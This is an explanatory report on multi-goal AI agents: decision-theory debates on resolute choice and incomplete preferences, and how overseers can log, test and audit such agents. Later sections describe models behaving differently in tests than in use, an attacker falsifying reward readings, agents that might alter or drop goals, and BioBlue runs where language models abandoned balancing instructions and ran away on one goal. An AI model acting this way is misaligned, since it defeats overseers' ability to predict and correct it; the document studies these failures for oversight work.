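The philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* leads to the same behavior for a different reason. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently if it started afresh later. It may therefore act against its current preference, whereas Machina's agent still ranks its plan highest at that point.

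*Sophisticated* agents take the opposite approach. They predict their later choices and adopt the best plan among those they will actually follow. *Naive* agents choose the plan that looks best and do not consider whether they will follow it. The example with the (3, 3) action separates the three types, if the naive and sophisticated agents consider only what can still happen when they reach the second step:

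| Agent | Announced plan | Action after (4, 0) | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Always choose (3, 3) | (0, 4) | 4 |
| Sophisticated | Balance the first reward | (0, 4) | 4 |
| Resolute | Always choose (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 5 |

The naive agent fails conformity because it does not follow its declared policy. The sophisticated agent conforms, but its declared policy is not the best one under SER. Only the resolute agent passes both conformity and correctness.

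*On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post, points out that Hammond's argument shows only that consistency and consequentialism together imply independence. An agent can also protect itself by staying consistent and giving up consequentialism. A resolute agent would refuse the exchange for (3, 3), so it would have no reason to pay the trader's fee. The post also counts sophisticated agents as safe from such schemes, but the agent that pays the fee in Gustafsson's argument is sophisticated. It pays because it predicts its own later choice.

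Gustafsson considers six accounts of how an agent could be resolute and rejects all of them as answers to the argument. If the agent prefers to deviate but follows the plan anyway, it acts against everything it cares about at that moment. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, the need for this change suggests that the original preferences were irrational. If adopting the plan makes deviation impossible, the agent has used an option that the original problem did not include, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. If the agent simply values sticking to plans, Gustafsson objects that having made a decision is not in itself a reason to carry it out.

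These objections concern whether the agent's preferences are rational, not whether a program will do what its developer announced. A program that looks up each action in a stored policy will follow that policy, whether or not it is rational. A program that replans at every step may depart from its announced policy unless its calculation includes the leftover limit or the branches that did not happen. An overseer of an SER agent therefore needs to know whether the agent replans and, if so, what information it uses. Pitis's historical discounting is a compromise between these designs, since the agent gives up its original weights gradually.

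Hill (2020) argues that standard treatments formalize dynamic consistency incorrectly and that a better version removes the conflict. Hill's main concern is *ambiguity*, where the agent does not know the probabilities. Bradley and Stefánsson use Hill's point that someone who will receive information before choosing is in a different situation from someone who must choose now, so the two can reasonably rank the same bets differently. An SER agent cannot use this defense because it ranks plans only by their average results. It must rank two plans with the same averages equally, whenever the information arrives.

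### Making fairness part of the outcome

Gustafsson agrees that the mother can reasonably prefer the coin toss, but denies that she violates independence. If she cares about fairness, "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes, so a complete description must distinguish them.

Suppose the treat is worth 1 whoever receives it, and following a fair toss is worth another 0.5. Tossing the coin and respecting the result is then worth 1.5, while choosing a child directly is worth 1. If the coin favors Abigail, giving her the treat is still worth 1.5 and giving it to Benjamin is worth 1, so the mother, who maximizes expected utility, has no reason to change her plan. In multi-goal terms, she has become an ESR agent whose state records the toss and its result. An overseer can predict that she will do what she announced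 if it can also see this record.

Redescribing outcomes risks making almost any behavior consistent with the axiom. For example, we could say that an agent that switches plans at every step values novelty. Gustafsson accepts that the axioms need to restrict what an agent may reasonably care about, and argues that fairness is a reasonable concern but avoiding exploitation for its own sake is not. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe the outcomes or drop the axiom. They point out that the redescription satisfies consequentialism formally, but perhaps not in spirit, because the past toss still affects the choice.

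Redescription works less well for limits on averages. A designer can include the fairness of a toss in a run's utility because it is a fact about that single run. But a machine's average power use depends on all its runs together, so no description of one fast hour can show whether the machine met an average limit of 4 kilowatts.

### A defense of strictly preferring lotteries

Proponents of *geometric rationality* reject the independence axiom. They hold that an agent made up of several interests should calculate each interest's expected utility separately, then maximize the geometric mean of the results. If all interests have equal weight, this is SER with the geometric mean as the utility function. Such an agent sometimes strictly prefers a lottery to every outcome in it.

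The main example treats a married couple, Alice and Bob, as one agent. They are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will receive a job offer in California, which Bob would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
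|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Bob** | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Maximizing the geometric mean is the same as maximizing the product. If California is not an option, the product is 4 for Atlanta and 5 for Boston, so Boston is the better city. A coin toss between the two cities is better still, because it gives Alice an expected 2.5 and Bob an expected 3, for a product of 7.5.

If the job offer is possible, the couple also needs a plan in case it does not come:

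- **California if possible, otherwise Atlanta:** Alice expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. The product is 13.12.
- **California if possible, otherwise Boston:** Alice expects 1 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The product is 9.

The couple should therefore plan on Atlanta, because Bob does so well if the offer comes that it is fair for Alice to get her way if it does not. This reverses the ranking of the two cities, which violates independence.

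Now suppose the offer does not come. The defense is that the couple would not pay even a small fee to switch from Atlanta to Boston, although they would choose Boston over Atlanta if California had never been possible. They are *updateless*, meaning that they keep following the policy that looked best before they learned what happened. They would go to Atlanta even if they had never discussed what to do without the offer, because that is what they would have decided in advance. Such an agent does what it announced, or what it would have announced if asked. However, an observer who learns of the couple only after the offer has failed would wrongly predict Boston.

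One objection is that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off than moving to Atlanta, but the example assumes that no efficient compensation is possible. Another is that the couple does not need a new theory of rationality, because a utility function can depend on facts such as whether Bob had a chance of getting the offer. It could rank Atlanta above Boston if the offer was possible but failed, and Boston above Atlanta if it was never possible. The couple would then maximize expected utility and still go to Atlanta.

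This works for any one set of probabilities, but the utility function must change when the probabilities do. If the chance of an offer is 1%, the plan with Atlanta has a product of about 4.3 and the plan with Boston about 5.1, so Boston is the better fallback. In both cases an offer was possible and did not come, so a utility function that reproduces the couple's choices must also depend on how likely the offer was. If the state records that chance, an ordinary expected-utility maximizer can follow the same plan without preferring to depart from it.

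## What happens if the goals are never merged into one ranking?

Without a utility function, an agent prefers one option to another only if the first is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. In the two-step example, the average total is (2 + 4m, 6 − 4m), where m is the overall probability of picking (4, 0) in the second step. Raising m helps the first goal and hurts the second by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to prefer any policy to any other.

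Economists call such preferences *incomplete*. If an agent's preferences are complete, then for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that having several goals does not by itself make preferences incomplete. A shopper may be indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, even though apples and oranges differ in kind. The two bundles are incomparable only if the shopper neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

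A small improvement, such as adding an apple to the first bundle, can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. An indifferent shopper will now prefer the first bundle, but a shopper who could not compare the bundles may still be unable to rank them.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

The alignment researcher John Wentworth modeled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the model with two people, David and John, who have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

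| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **David** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **John** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

They swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either.

The pizza they end up with depends on the order of the offers. Suppose they start with cheese. If a shop offers anchovy and then pepperoni, they accept the anchovy, and David vetoes the pepperoni. If it offers pepperoni first, they accept it, and John vetoes the anchovy. The committee doesn't need a separate record of past offers to behave this way, because it only compares each offer with the pizza it has.

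No utility function over toppings describes these choices. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, but both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Beyond the pizza example, a large enough committee can reproduce any transitive ranking of finitely many options that contains no cycles. Wentworth was originally interested in financial markets, where traders accept only trades that suit them. The market's later choices depend on how earlier trades distributed wealth among the traders, which an observer cannot see from the market's total holdings.

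### A gain the committee misses

Such a committee never loses money by trading in a circle, so Wentworth at first saw nothing wrong with it. But it can miss a gain that both members want. Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza, and the shop will exchange mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, but not mushroom for pepperoni directly. John vetoes the first exchange because it would lower his utility from 2 to 1. They keep the mushroom pizza, although making both exchanges would have raised David's utility from 1 to 2 and John's from 2 to 3.

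Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members would prevent such losses by signing a contract in advance. John gives up his veto on exchanging mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on exchanging anchovy for pepperoni. The committee then has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

This contract can be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose that with probability 1/4 they have mushroom and the shop offers anchovy, and with probability 3/4 they have anchovy and the shop offers pepperoni. There are no further offers. If both members give up their vetoes, David loses anchovy more often than he gains it. A randomized contract solves this:

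| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| John gives up his veto, David does so with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.50 |

The third contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and shifts all of mushroom's probability to pepperoni, so both members gain. They make the random draw when they sign, so the contract is a one-time lottery over rankings. If David keeps his veto, anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked relative to each other, but both now rank above mushroom. A utility function can then describe the committee by treating the two as tied.

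Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any three options A, B and C where the agent prefers B to A but cannot rank C against either. They add a preference for C over A with one probability, which makes C more common, and a preference for B over C with another, which makes C less common. Some pair of probabilities therefore leaves C's frequency unchanged while shifting probability from A to B. If no three options fit this pattern, the agent already behaves like a utility maximizer. They conclude that an agent that avoids all such losses must maximize a utility function.

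### Whether the contract is an improvement

The randomized contract is an improvement only if the better odds it gives are enough, because no single run ends with a topping that the committee ranks above the one it would otherwise have had. Some runs end with anchovy instead of mushroom and others with pepperoni instead of anchovy, and the committee cannot rank either pair.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson defend *stochastic dominance*, which requires an agent to prefer a gamble that gives it better chances of the outcomes it prefers. A rival principle, *statewise maximality*, allows an agent to keep a gamble if the outcome is certain not to be worse than what the alternative would have given. Under that principle, a single agent with these preferences could refuse the contract. David and John would still sign, because each has a utility function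 and expects to gain. So the argument for contracts is stronger for a real committee than for an agent that behaves like one.

Wentworth and Lorell also list weaknesses in their own argument. If David and John disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no odds that suit both, although they could then bet with each other. The argument assumes that the members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

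### Thornley's reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the loss comes from this shortsightedness rather than from the gaps in the ranking. A committee that looked ahead would see that it could trade its way from mushroom to pepperoni, and would accept the first trade without any contract. Instead of the veto, Thornley proposes ruling out any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends at least as well for every member and better for at least one. The agent may choose freely among the remaining sequences.

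An agent that accepts any swap it does not consider worse can still end up worse off. Suppose it prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If it swaps pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, it ends with something worse than it had. Gustafsson uses money-pump arguments to defend completeness. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that such arguments are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. The agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

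The possible final toppings under each rule are:

| Rule | Mushroom, then offers of anchovy and pepperoni | Pepperoni, then offers of anchovy and mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
| Accept or refuse any swap that is not worse, without planning or memory | Mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni | Pepperoni, anchovy or mushroom |
| Thornley's rule | Anchovy or pepperoni | Pepperoni or anchovy |

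Thornley's rule ensures only that the agent never ends up with something it ranks below another result it could have had. It does not guarantee a gain for every member. In the first sequence, for example, the agent may stop at anchovy, which leaves John worse off than at the start.

Wentworth objected that real agents don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers by treating an uncertain future offer as a gamble. Suppose the agent has mushroom and can trade it for anchovy now, and the shop will later offer pepperoni with probability c. If the agent plans to accept the pepperoni, David expects 3 − c and John expects 1 + 2c, compared with 1 and 2 from keeping the mushroom. If c is at least ½, keeping the mushroom is ruled out. If c is below ½, John expects less from trading than from keeping the mushroom, so the agent may do either.

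An agent that cannot see any future offers may still miss the pepperoni, but it does not know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a farsighted designer might fill the gaps in a shortsighted agent's ranking. The contract argument therefore applies more to how people build or train such agents than to what an agent would choose for itself.

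### Petersen's rule

Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this reply into a set of theorems, motivated by Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems willing to shut down. The rule, called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, works as follows at each decision:

1. List every plan that is still available, including what it prescribes after each possible event.
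2. Remove every plan that is worse than another on the list. Then remove any plan that the agent considers exactly as good as a removed one, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. If some of the remaining plans passed this test at an earlier decision and others failed it, remove those that failed.
4. Follow any plan that is left.

The second step comes from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley proved that this step always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are *Suzumura consistent*, meaning that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference. This condition is weaker than transitivity.

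The third step requires memory. In the sequence from pepperoni to anchovy to mushroom, the plan that ends with mushroom fails at the start because keeping pepperoni is better. Once the agent takes anchovy, pepperoni is no longer available, and the second step alone would allow both anchovy and mushroom. The agent rejects mushroom because it remembers that the plan failed at the start. It can store the list of plans that passed at the start instead of its full history, but that list may be long.

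Petersen proved that if the agent knows all its future options, it can reach exactly the results that pass the test at the start. A plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable at every later decision it leads to. This is a form of dynamic consistency for agents that have several acceptable plans instead of one best plan.

When there are random events, the result also requires stable preferences, and each member of the committee must in effect value a plan by averaging over the possible events, as an expected-utility maximizer does. The theorem therefore does not help an SER agent that violates the independence axiom. If an agent simply recalculates at each decision, the probability of an event also must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. A sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices, does not need this condition. A resolute agent keeps to its original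 plan anyway.

### Does choosing a plan complete the ranking?

Wentworth argues against Petersen that the agent fills the gaps in its ranking as soon as it chooses a plan, and from then on acts like an agent with complete preferences that favor that plan. Petersen calls this kind of worry *trammelling*.

Petersen replies that what an agent chose is different from what it had to choose. Suppose a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will stop, but it could equally well have gone to the water, and it might if offered the same choice again. Wentworth answers that safety depends on what the agent actually does, not on which other plans it could have chosen.

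Both descriptions are accurate. During a single run, an overseer can treat the agent as if it had a complete ranking, but can't rely on that ranking after a restart, because the agent may choose another plan. Petersen's case for known decision problems rests on this conceptual argument, not on a theorem.

The theorems cover an agent that discovers options it had never considered. Suppose it chooses anchovy over pepperoni, believing this to be its last decision, and the shop then offers mushroom. An extended version of the rule makes the agent always refuse mushroom in this situation, because mushroom is worse than the pepperoni it gave up. The agent has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, so the rule has in effect filled a gap in its preferences.

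Petersen proved a limit on how far this can go when the options fall into classes, with every pair comparable within a class and no pair comparable across classes. The agent can then always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. But the pizza toppings don't divide this way, because sausage is comparable with both mushroom and anchovy, which are not comparable with each other. The same problem arises whenever an agent compares results goal by goal, since (7, 7) beats both (6, 2) and (2, 6), but neither of those beats the other. The limit therefore does not cover many ordinary multi-goal problems.

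Another result assumes only that preferences are transitive and that the environment has no random events. The agent then remains free to choose among options it cannot compare, as long as it does not prefer any other possible result to any of them. This would apply to anchovy and pepperoni if sausage were not available.

It may also be hard to keep the ranking incomplete. Thornley concedes that an agent may not mind forming a preference between options it had left unranked, because the choices that follow would not be worse by its current standards.

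### What an observer can infer about the goals

If an agent picks anchovy over pepperoni, it may prefer anchovy, be indifferent, or be unable to compare them. Under Petersen's rule, even consistent choices can mislead. An observer who sees the agent refuse mushroom every time, but doesn't know that it earlier gave up pepperoni, will wrongly conclude that it prefers anchovy to mushroom.

Fresh choices without this history are more informative. Suppose the agent always picks pepperoni over mushroom, but its choices vary when either one is offered against anchovy. If its preferences are transitive, it cannot be indifferent in both cases, so its ranking must have a gap. This conclusion depends on assumptions like transitivity, and Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness. Transitivity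 is not a safe assumption for people, because the data in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) show departures from completeness and transitivity together.

The test also fails if the agent always breaks ties the same way, since the rule permits variation but does not require it. And an observer often cannot choose which options the agent faces. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that, in that case, checking whether choices fit an incomplete ranking is computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations.

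An observer can learn more about an agent's preferences if the agent can name several acceptable options. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes three people choosing between planting trees and building a playground. One prefers the trees and the other two are indifferent. If each must name one option, the two may pick the playground and outvote the first person, although planting trees would be better for one person and no worse for the others. The trees win if the indifferent people can name both options. An agent could also be allowed to postpone the choice. *Towards a positive economic theory of indecisiveness* treats a chooser as indecisive exactly when it strictly prefers postponing to committing to either option now.

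Data used to train AI systems on human preferences often don't record when people find two options incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes always making people pick one of two answers, because forced choices between incomparable options can make a rational person look inconsistent. The opposite mistake is to treat missing data as a gap in the person's preferences. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) distinguishes an agent that has no ranking from an observer who does not yet know the agent's ranking, and notes that the difference affects what information the observer should collect.

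## What can an observer predict from watching or testing the agent?

To predict an agent's actions, an observer needs a record of everything those actions depend on. For a multi-goal agent, this often includes the rewards it has received. In the two-step example, the first reward is random, so an agent that balances it and an agent that repeats it both pick each action half the time in the second state, and their choices vary from run to run just as coin tosses would. An observer who logs only states and actions therefore cannot tell these two policies from each other or from tossing a coin, however many runs the log covers. Yet the ESR is 4 for balancing, 2 for tossing a coin and 0 for repeating.

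If the log includes the first reward, a single run in which the agent repeats that reward rules out the balancing policy. A coin-tossing agent repeats the first reward in half of its runs, so it has a 1/1,024 chance of looking like a balancing agent ten times in a row.

### What a log has to contain

Action counts are enough to calculate SER, but not to calculate ESR or predict a single run. With discounting, a memoryless policy can always match the action counts of a history-dependent one. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that this also holds without discounting and for infinitely many states, if the expected visit counts satisfy a mild finiteness condition.

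Suppose there is one state with two actions, "continue" and "stop", and one agent always continues three times and then stops. A memoryless agent that continues with probability 3/4 also continues three times on average before stopping. But the first agent's runs all have the same length, while the memoryless agent continues exactly three times in only about 11% of runs (27/256). An observer can see this difference quickly if they keep each run separate and in order, but not if they pool all the actions into one table.

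Laroche and colleagues also proved that any run the history-dependent agent produces has a positive probability under its memoryless counterpart. So if every logged run stops after three repetitions, the memoryless policy is very unlikely but still possible. A single run of another length would disprove the fixed rule.

For an agent that uses accumulated reward, the log should record the step number, the state, the action and each goal's reward as the agent received it, at every step. If the agent carries memory from one run to the next, the log should also record the order of the runs.

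### Memory, chance or an unknown utility function

An agent that acts differently on two visits to the same state may be using memory or chance. An observer who does not know the agent's utility function may still fail to predict an agent that uses neither. The observer needs different data to settle each case.

To detect memory in the agent, an observer has to test whether the past helps to predict the next action. One way is to group the logged choices by some feature of the past, such as the accumulated reward, and check whether the choices differ between groups. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) develops a related statistical test of whether the environment's next state and reward can be predicted from the recorded state alone. The two-step example would pass that test, although the best ESR policy there needs memory.

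An observer can identify randomization more easily by copying the agent mid-run, with its memory intact, and giving each copy fresh random numbers. If the copies act differently, the agent is randomizing at that step. If they all act alike, the agent may still have used a one-time lottery earlier in the run, because every copy has the same lottery result. To check for this, the observer has to restart the agent repeatedly from the beginning and give it the same rewards each time.

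Variation that looks random in an agent's logs may come from its memory of something the logs leave out. An observer also cannot determine from logs how much a deterministic agent remembers. In 1956, Edward Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of tests, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently under further tests. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) gives a short proof based on the fact that any finite table of inputs and outputs could be part of a larger machine's table. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) explains that observations can thus set a minimum on the number of hidden states but never a maximum.

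The problem becomes manageable if the observer has a rich enough sample. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (2016) presents MooreMI, an algorithm that reconstructs a machine with finitely many hidden states from records of its inputs and outputs. It finds the right machine once the records include certain informative sequences. But by Moore's theorem, the observer cannot tell from the records alone whether they include enough. If the developer discloses a limit on the agent's memory, the observer learns something that could not be established by watching the agent, however long.

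To identify an unknown utility function, an observer needs to see the agent choose at different accumulated totals. In the two-step example, an agent that maximizes the smaller total and one that maximizes the product of the totals both balance their first reward. Their choices differ if each has already obtained (2, 2) and can take either (1, 1) or (0, 4) as its last reward, which would bring the totals to (3, 3) or (2, 6). The first agent would take (1, 1), because the smaller total would then be 3 instead of 2. The second would take (0, 4), because the product would then be 12 instead of 9.

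The utility function may also change during use. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that learn a set of policies for different trade-offs and leave the choice among them until run time. In one such system, the agent watches a person's reaction after each action. If the person seems displeased, it apologizes, updates its model of the person's preferences and switches to another policy. An observer who does not log these switches could mistake the changes in behavior for randomness.

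Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, support research on multi-goal agents but doubt that such agents are easier to predict, because the possible combinations of goals grow exponentially with the number of goals. They also warn that an agent whose goals conflict strongly might have an incentive to alter or drop some of them. A commenter on their essay argued that multi-goal agents have an advantage for oversight because a person can inspect the agent's separate estimates for each goal. This helps only if the developer exposes those estimates, since the final action does not reveal them.

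### Why the agent needs rewards after deployment

A developer can usually switch off the reward signal when an ordinary single-goal agent finishes training, because its policy then needs only the current state. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent that uses accumulated reward still needs each new reward to update its running total, even after it stops learning.

Needing the accumulated reward is no obstacle in a video game or in online trading, where the software that computed the rewards in training is still available. It can be a serious obstacle for robots. Vamplew and Foale cite robots that learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids. These robots act on camera images, but their developers also used thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers to compute the rewards. A single-goal robot can work outside the laboratory without this extra equipment, but a robot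 that needs its accumulated reward would still require it.

A similar problem arises when a developer trains an agent in a simulator and then moves it to a physical machine. The simulator may compute rewards from internal variables, such as the exact force on an object, that nobody can measure on the real machine.

Reward sensors can also fail while the environment sensors keep working. Suppose the reward sensor in the two-step example breaks and always reports (0, 0). The agent still observes that it has reached the second state, but not which reward it received first. The combination of that state and a total reward of (0, 0) never came up in training, so the agent's response is hard to predict. Whatever it chooses, the choice cannot depend on the true first reward, so its ESR falls from 4 to 2.

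### When the signal is wrong or altered

A false reward reading can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose the agent first receives (4, 0), but an attacker changes the reading to (0, 4). The balancing agent then picks (4, 0) and ends with (8, 0), which has a utility of 0. If this happens in every run, the agent's ESR is 0, which is worse than if it had no reward signal. The attacker needs no access to the agent's policy and does not have to change the agent's observations of its surroundings.

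A log that relies on the same sensor would not reveal the failure. It would show a first reward of (0, 4), a second reward of (4, 0) and a balanced total. The agent also did what its policy prescribes for the reading it received. To find the fault, an overseer needs a separate measurement of the actual reward for each goal. The overseer still needs the original reading to explain the action.

Small errors can also matter, because each one stays in the running total until the run ends. If a sensor overstates the first goal's reward by 0.1 at every step, the recorded total is 10 too high after 100 steps. An agent that keeps its recorded totals equal will then leave the first goal's true total about 10 points behind the second's. Random errors partly cancel out, but the accumulated error from a constant bias keeps growing.

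### Substitute reward models

If true rewards will not be available, Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to estimate them from the states and actions. This is easier than the usual task of inferring rewards from human preferences or demonstrations, because the developer has examples of the true rewards from training.

An extended version of the two-step example shows the difficulty. The agent first chooses between a risky route, which leads to the original problem, and a safe route, which always ends with a total of (3, 3). A reward model trained on this extended problem learns the average first reward on the risky route, which is (2, 2).

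| Rewards used in training | Rewards used after deployment | Policy | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Risky route, then balance | 4 |
| True | Substitute | Risky route, then a choice that ignores the true first reward | 2 |
| Substitute | Substitute | Safe route | 3 |

The model's average is correct, but the agent fails because it needs to know which reward it got in the current run, which an average can't show. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that a developer who expects to lose access to the true rewards train the agent on the substitute from the start.

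This advice works in their example but can fail if the developer also uses the substitute to score the agent. Suppose the second step of the risky route has another action that yields (2, 2). Under the substitute, the risky route can now give (2, 2) twice, for a total of (4, 4) and a utility of 4, so the agent would prefer it to the safe route. But the true total would be (6, 2) or (2, 6), so every run would have a utility of 2 instead of the safe route's 3. The developer should score the agent in training with the true rewards, while the agent bases its actions on the substitute, which is all it will have later.

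Methods for this already exist in research on agents that see more during training than after deployment, and Vamplew and Foale mention two. A developer can train a policy that uses the full information and then derive a second policy that doesn't need it. Alternatively, the developer can use the full information only to estimate how good each action is, while the agent learns a policy that uses only the limited view.

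Averages are less of a problem under SER. If an SER agent already tracks expected rewards so that it doesn't correct for luck in single runs, it can keep using the same reward model after deployment.

### Tests that start from zero

Many tests reset the agent before each run, which also resets its accumulated reward. If the runs are short, the agent never reaches the large totals it may reach in use, however many times the test is repeated.

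Suppose that at each step an agent adds either (4, 0) or (0, 4) to a pair of totals, and a run's utility is the first total, capped at 100, plus half the second. One optimal policy is to choose (4, 0) until the first total reaches 100 and then switch to (0, 4). An agent following this policy always chooses (4, 0) in a 20-step test, because the first total never exceeds 80. A thousand such tests produce 20,000 identical choices. In a 200-step run, the agent switches after step 25 and chooses (0, 4) for the remaining 175.

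*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyzes a more general form of this problem, in which a model's behavior depends on a condition that is rare in tests but common in use. In one of its examples, a language model is tested on hardly any toxic messages, although some of its later users write little else. The paper is partly about models that detect when they are being tested, but the agent with the threshold at 100 does not need to detect anything, because the reset alone keeps it from reaching the totals at which its behavior changes.

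An overseer with access to the agent's memory can avoid the problem by starting short tests with different accumulated totals. In the example, one test that starts at (100, 0) would reveal the switch. The possible totals are usually too numerous to test them all, so the overseer needs the utility function, or at least its thresholds, to choose useful ones. Without access to the memory, the only direct test is to run the agent for as long as it is expected to run in use.

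### Language models in long runs

Long tests of language models have found changes in behavior that a short test would miss. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks, with 10 runs of 100 steps for each model and task. At every step, the model received the current values and its rewards as text and replied with the amounts it wanted to consume or harvest. It could also see the full history of the run. The tasks were:

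- **Sustainability:** harvest a resource that regrows more slowly when less of it is left.
- **Single-goal homeostasis:** keep one value close to a target despite random changes.
- **Multi-goal homeostasis:** do the same for two independent values.
- **Balancing:** divide a limited harvest at each step between two goals with diminishing returns, so that a further unit is worth less to a goal that already has a lot.

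In the homeostasis tasks, the reward fell if a value moved too far from its target in either direction. Both models usually kept a single value near its target but had systematic failures with two. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both values near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second value, which was 37 above its target at step 51 and 227 above it at the end. In another run, the amounts it added grew by about 5 at a time, with a few interruptions, and reached 325 by step 99. The second value ended 10,978 above its target. In the steps Pihlakas and Kuriakose published from that run, the first value stayed within 10 of its target, so the model could still regulate one value.

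In the balancing task, some runs also ended with every unit going to one goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it gave all 10 units to the first goal, and the final totals were 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals improved the results but did not prevent every failure. With the hint, GPT-4o mini started with an even split, then moved one more unit to the second goal at each step until the first got nothing. Its final totals were 125 and 1,105.

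In the sustainability task, GPT-4o mini often let the resource grow to its maximum and then harvested too little, repeating amounts such as 2, 3 and 4 in a cycle. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) adds that a model usually did not recover once such a failure had begun, although some runs went well to the end. The published excerpts show that 40 good steps are weak evidence about the next 60. They illustrate types of failure without giving overall failure rates, so they can't be used to estimate how often a run goes wrong. Both models date from 2024, so the results are also weak evidence about how often current models would fail.

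These experiments do not show that the models compute an augmented state. The models saw the current values at every step, so they could have chosen well without adding up past rewards. In the balancing task, for example, a model could have given more to whichever goal had the smaller total. Pihlakas and Kuriakose acknowledge that the models did not strictly need the history, and present the results as evidence about behavior, not mechanisms. Because the current values were visible, the failures also do not show that the models forgot what they had obtained.

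One of their hypotheses is that a model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following its instructions. Its policy would then depend on history through its past actions instead of its accumulated reward. The steady shift from (5, 5) to (0, 10) fits this hypothesis. An experimenter could test it by showing a model the same current totals with different records of past actions. If the model's choice changed, the totals alone could not explain it. They also suggest that training on weighted sums of rewards may favor concentrating on one goal.

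A later revision of *BioBlue* puts more emphasis on the idea of pattern continuation, but leaves open why the runaway behavior appears only with several goals. The failures began long before the history filled the models' context windows. Pihlakas and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Vending-Bench*, where language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, with no clear link to when its context window filled up.

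Limited memory can still cause failures in other systems. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, describes agents that compress their history to save space. Compression may drop a safety constraint that the task has not yet required. A developer who relies on a running total in the transcript faces the same risk and can avoid it by storing the total separately.

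Three Laws, the research collective behind these tests, later posted *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* (December 2025), which proposes utility functions with target ranges or diminishing returns. In July 2026 the group posted an obedience experiment modeled on Stanley Milgram's, which does not test how agents balance goals.

*Emergence World* (2026) is a longer test, designed partly to measure how well an agent's early behavior predicts what it does much later. It runs five simulated worlds with ten language-model agents each. The worlds have the same rules, roles and starting resources, and differ only in the underlying models. Four worlds each use a different model, and the fifth mixes all four.

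## How can an overseer check that the agent followed its declared policy?

If the declared policy is deterministic, an overseer can check that the agent followed it by running the policy on the logged inputs and comparing each prescribed action with the one the agent took. In Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, the computer scientist Edward Felten called this kind of check trivial as long as the rule and all of its inputs are public.

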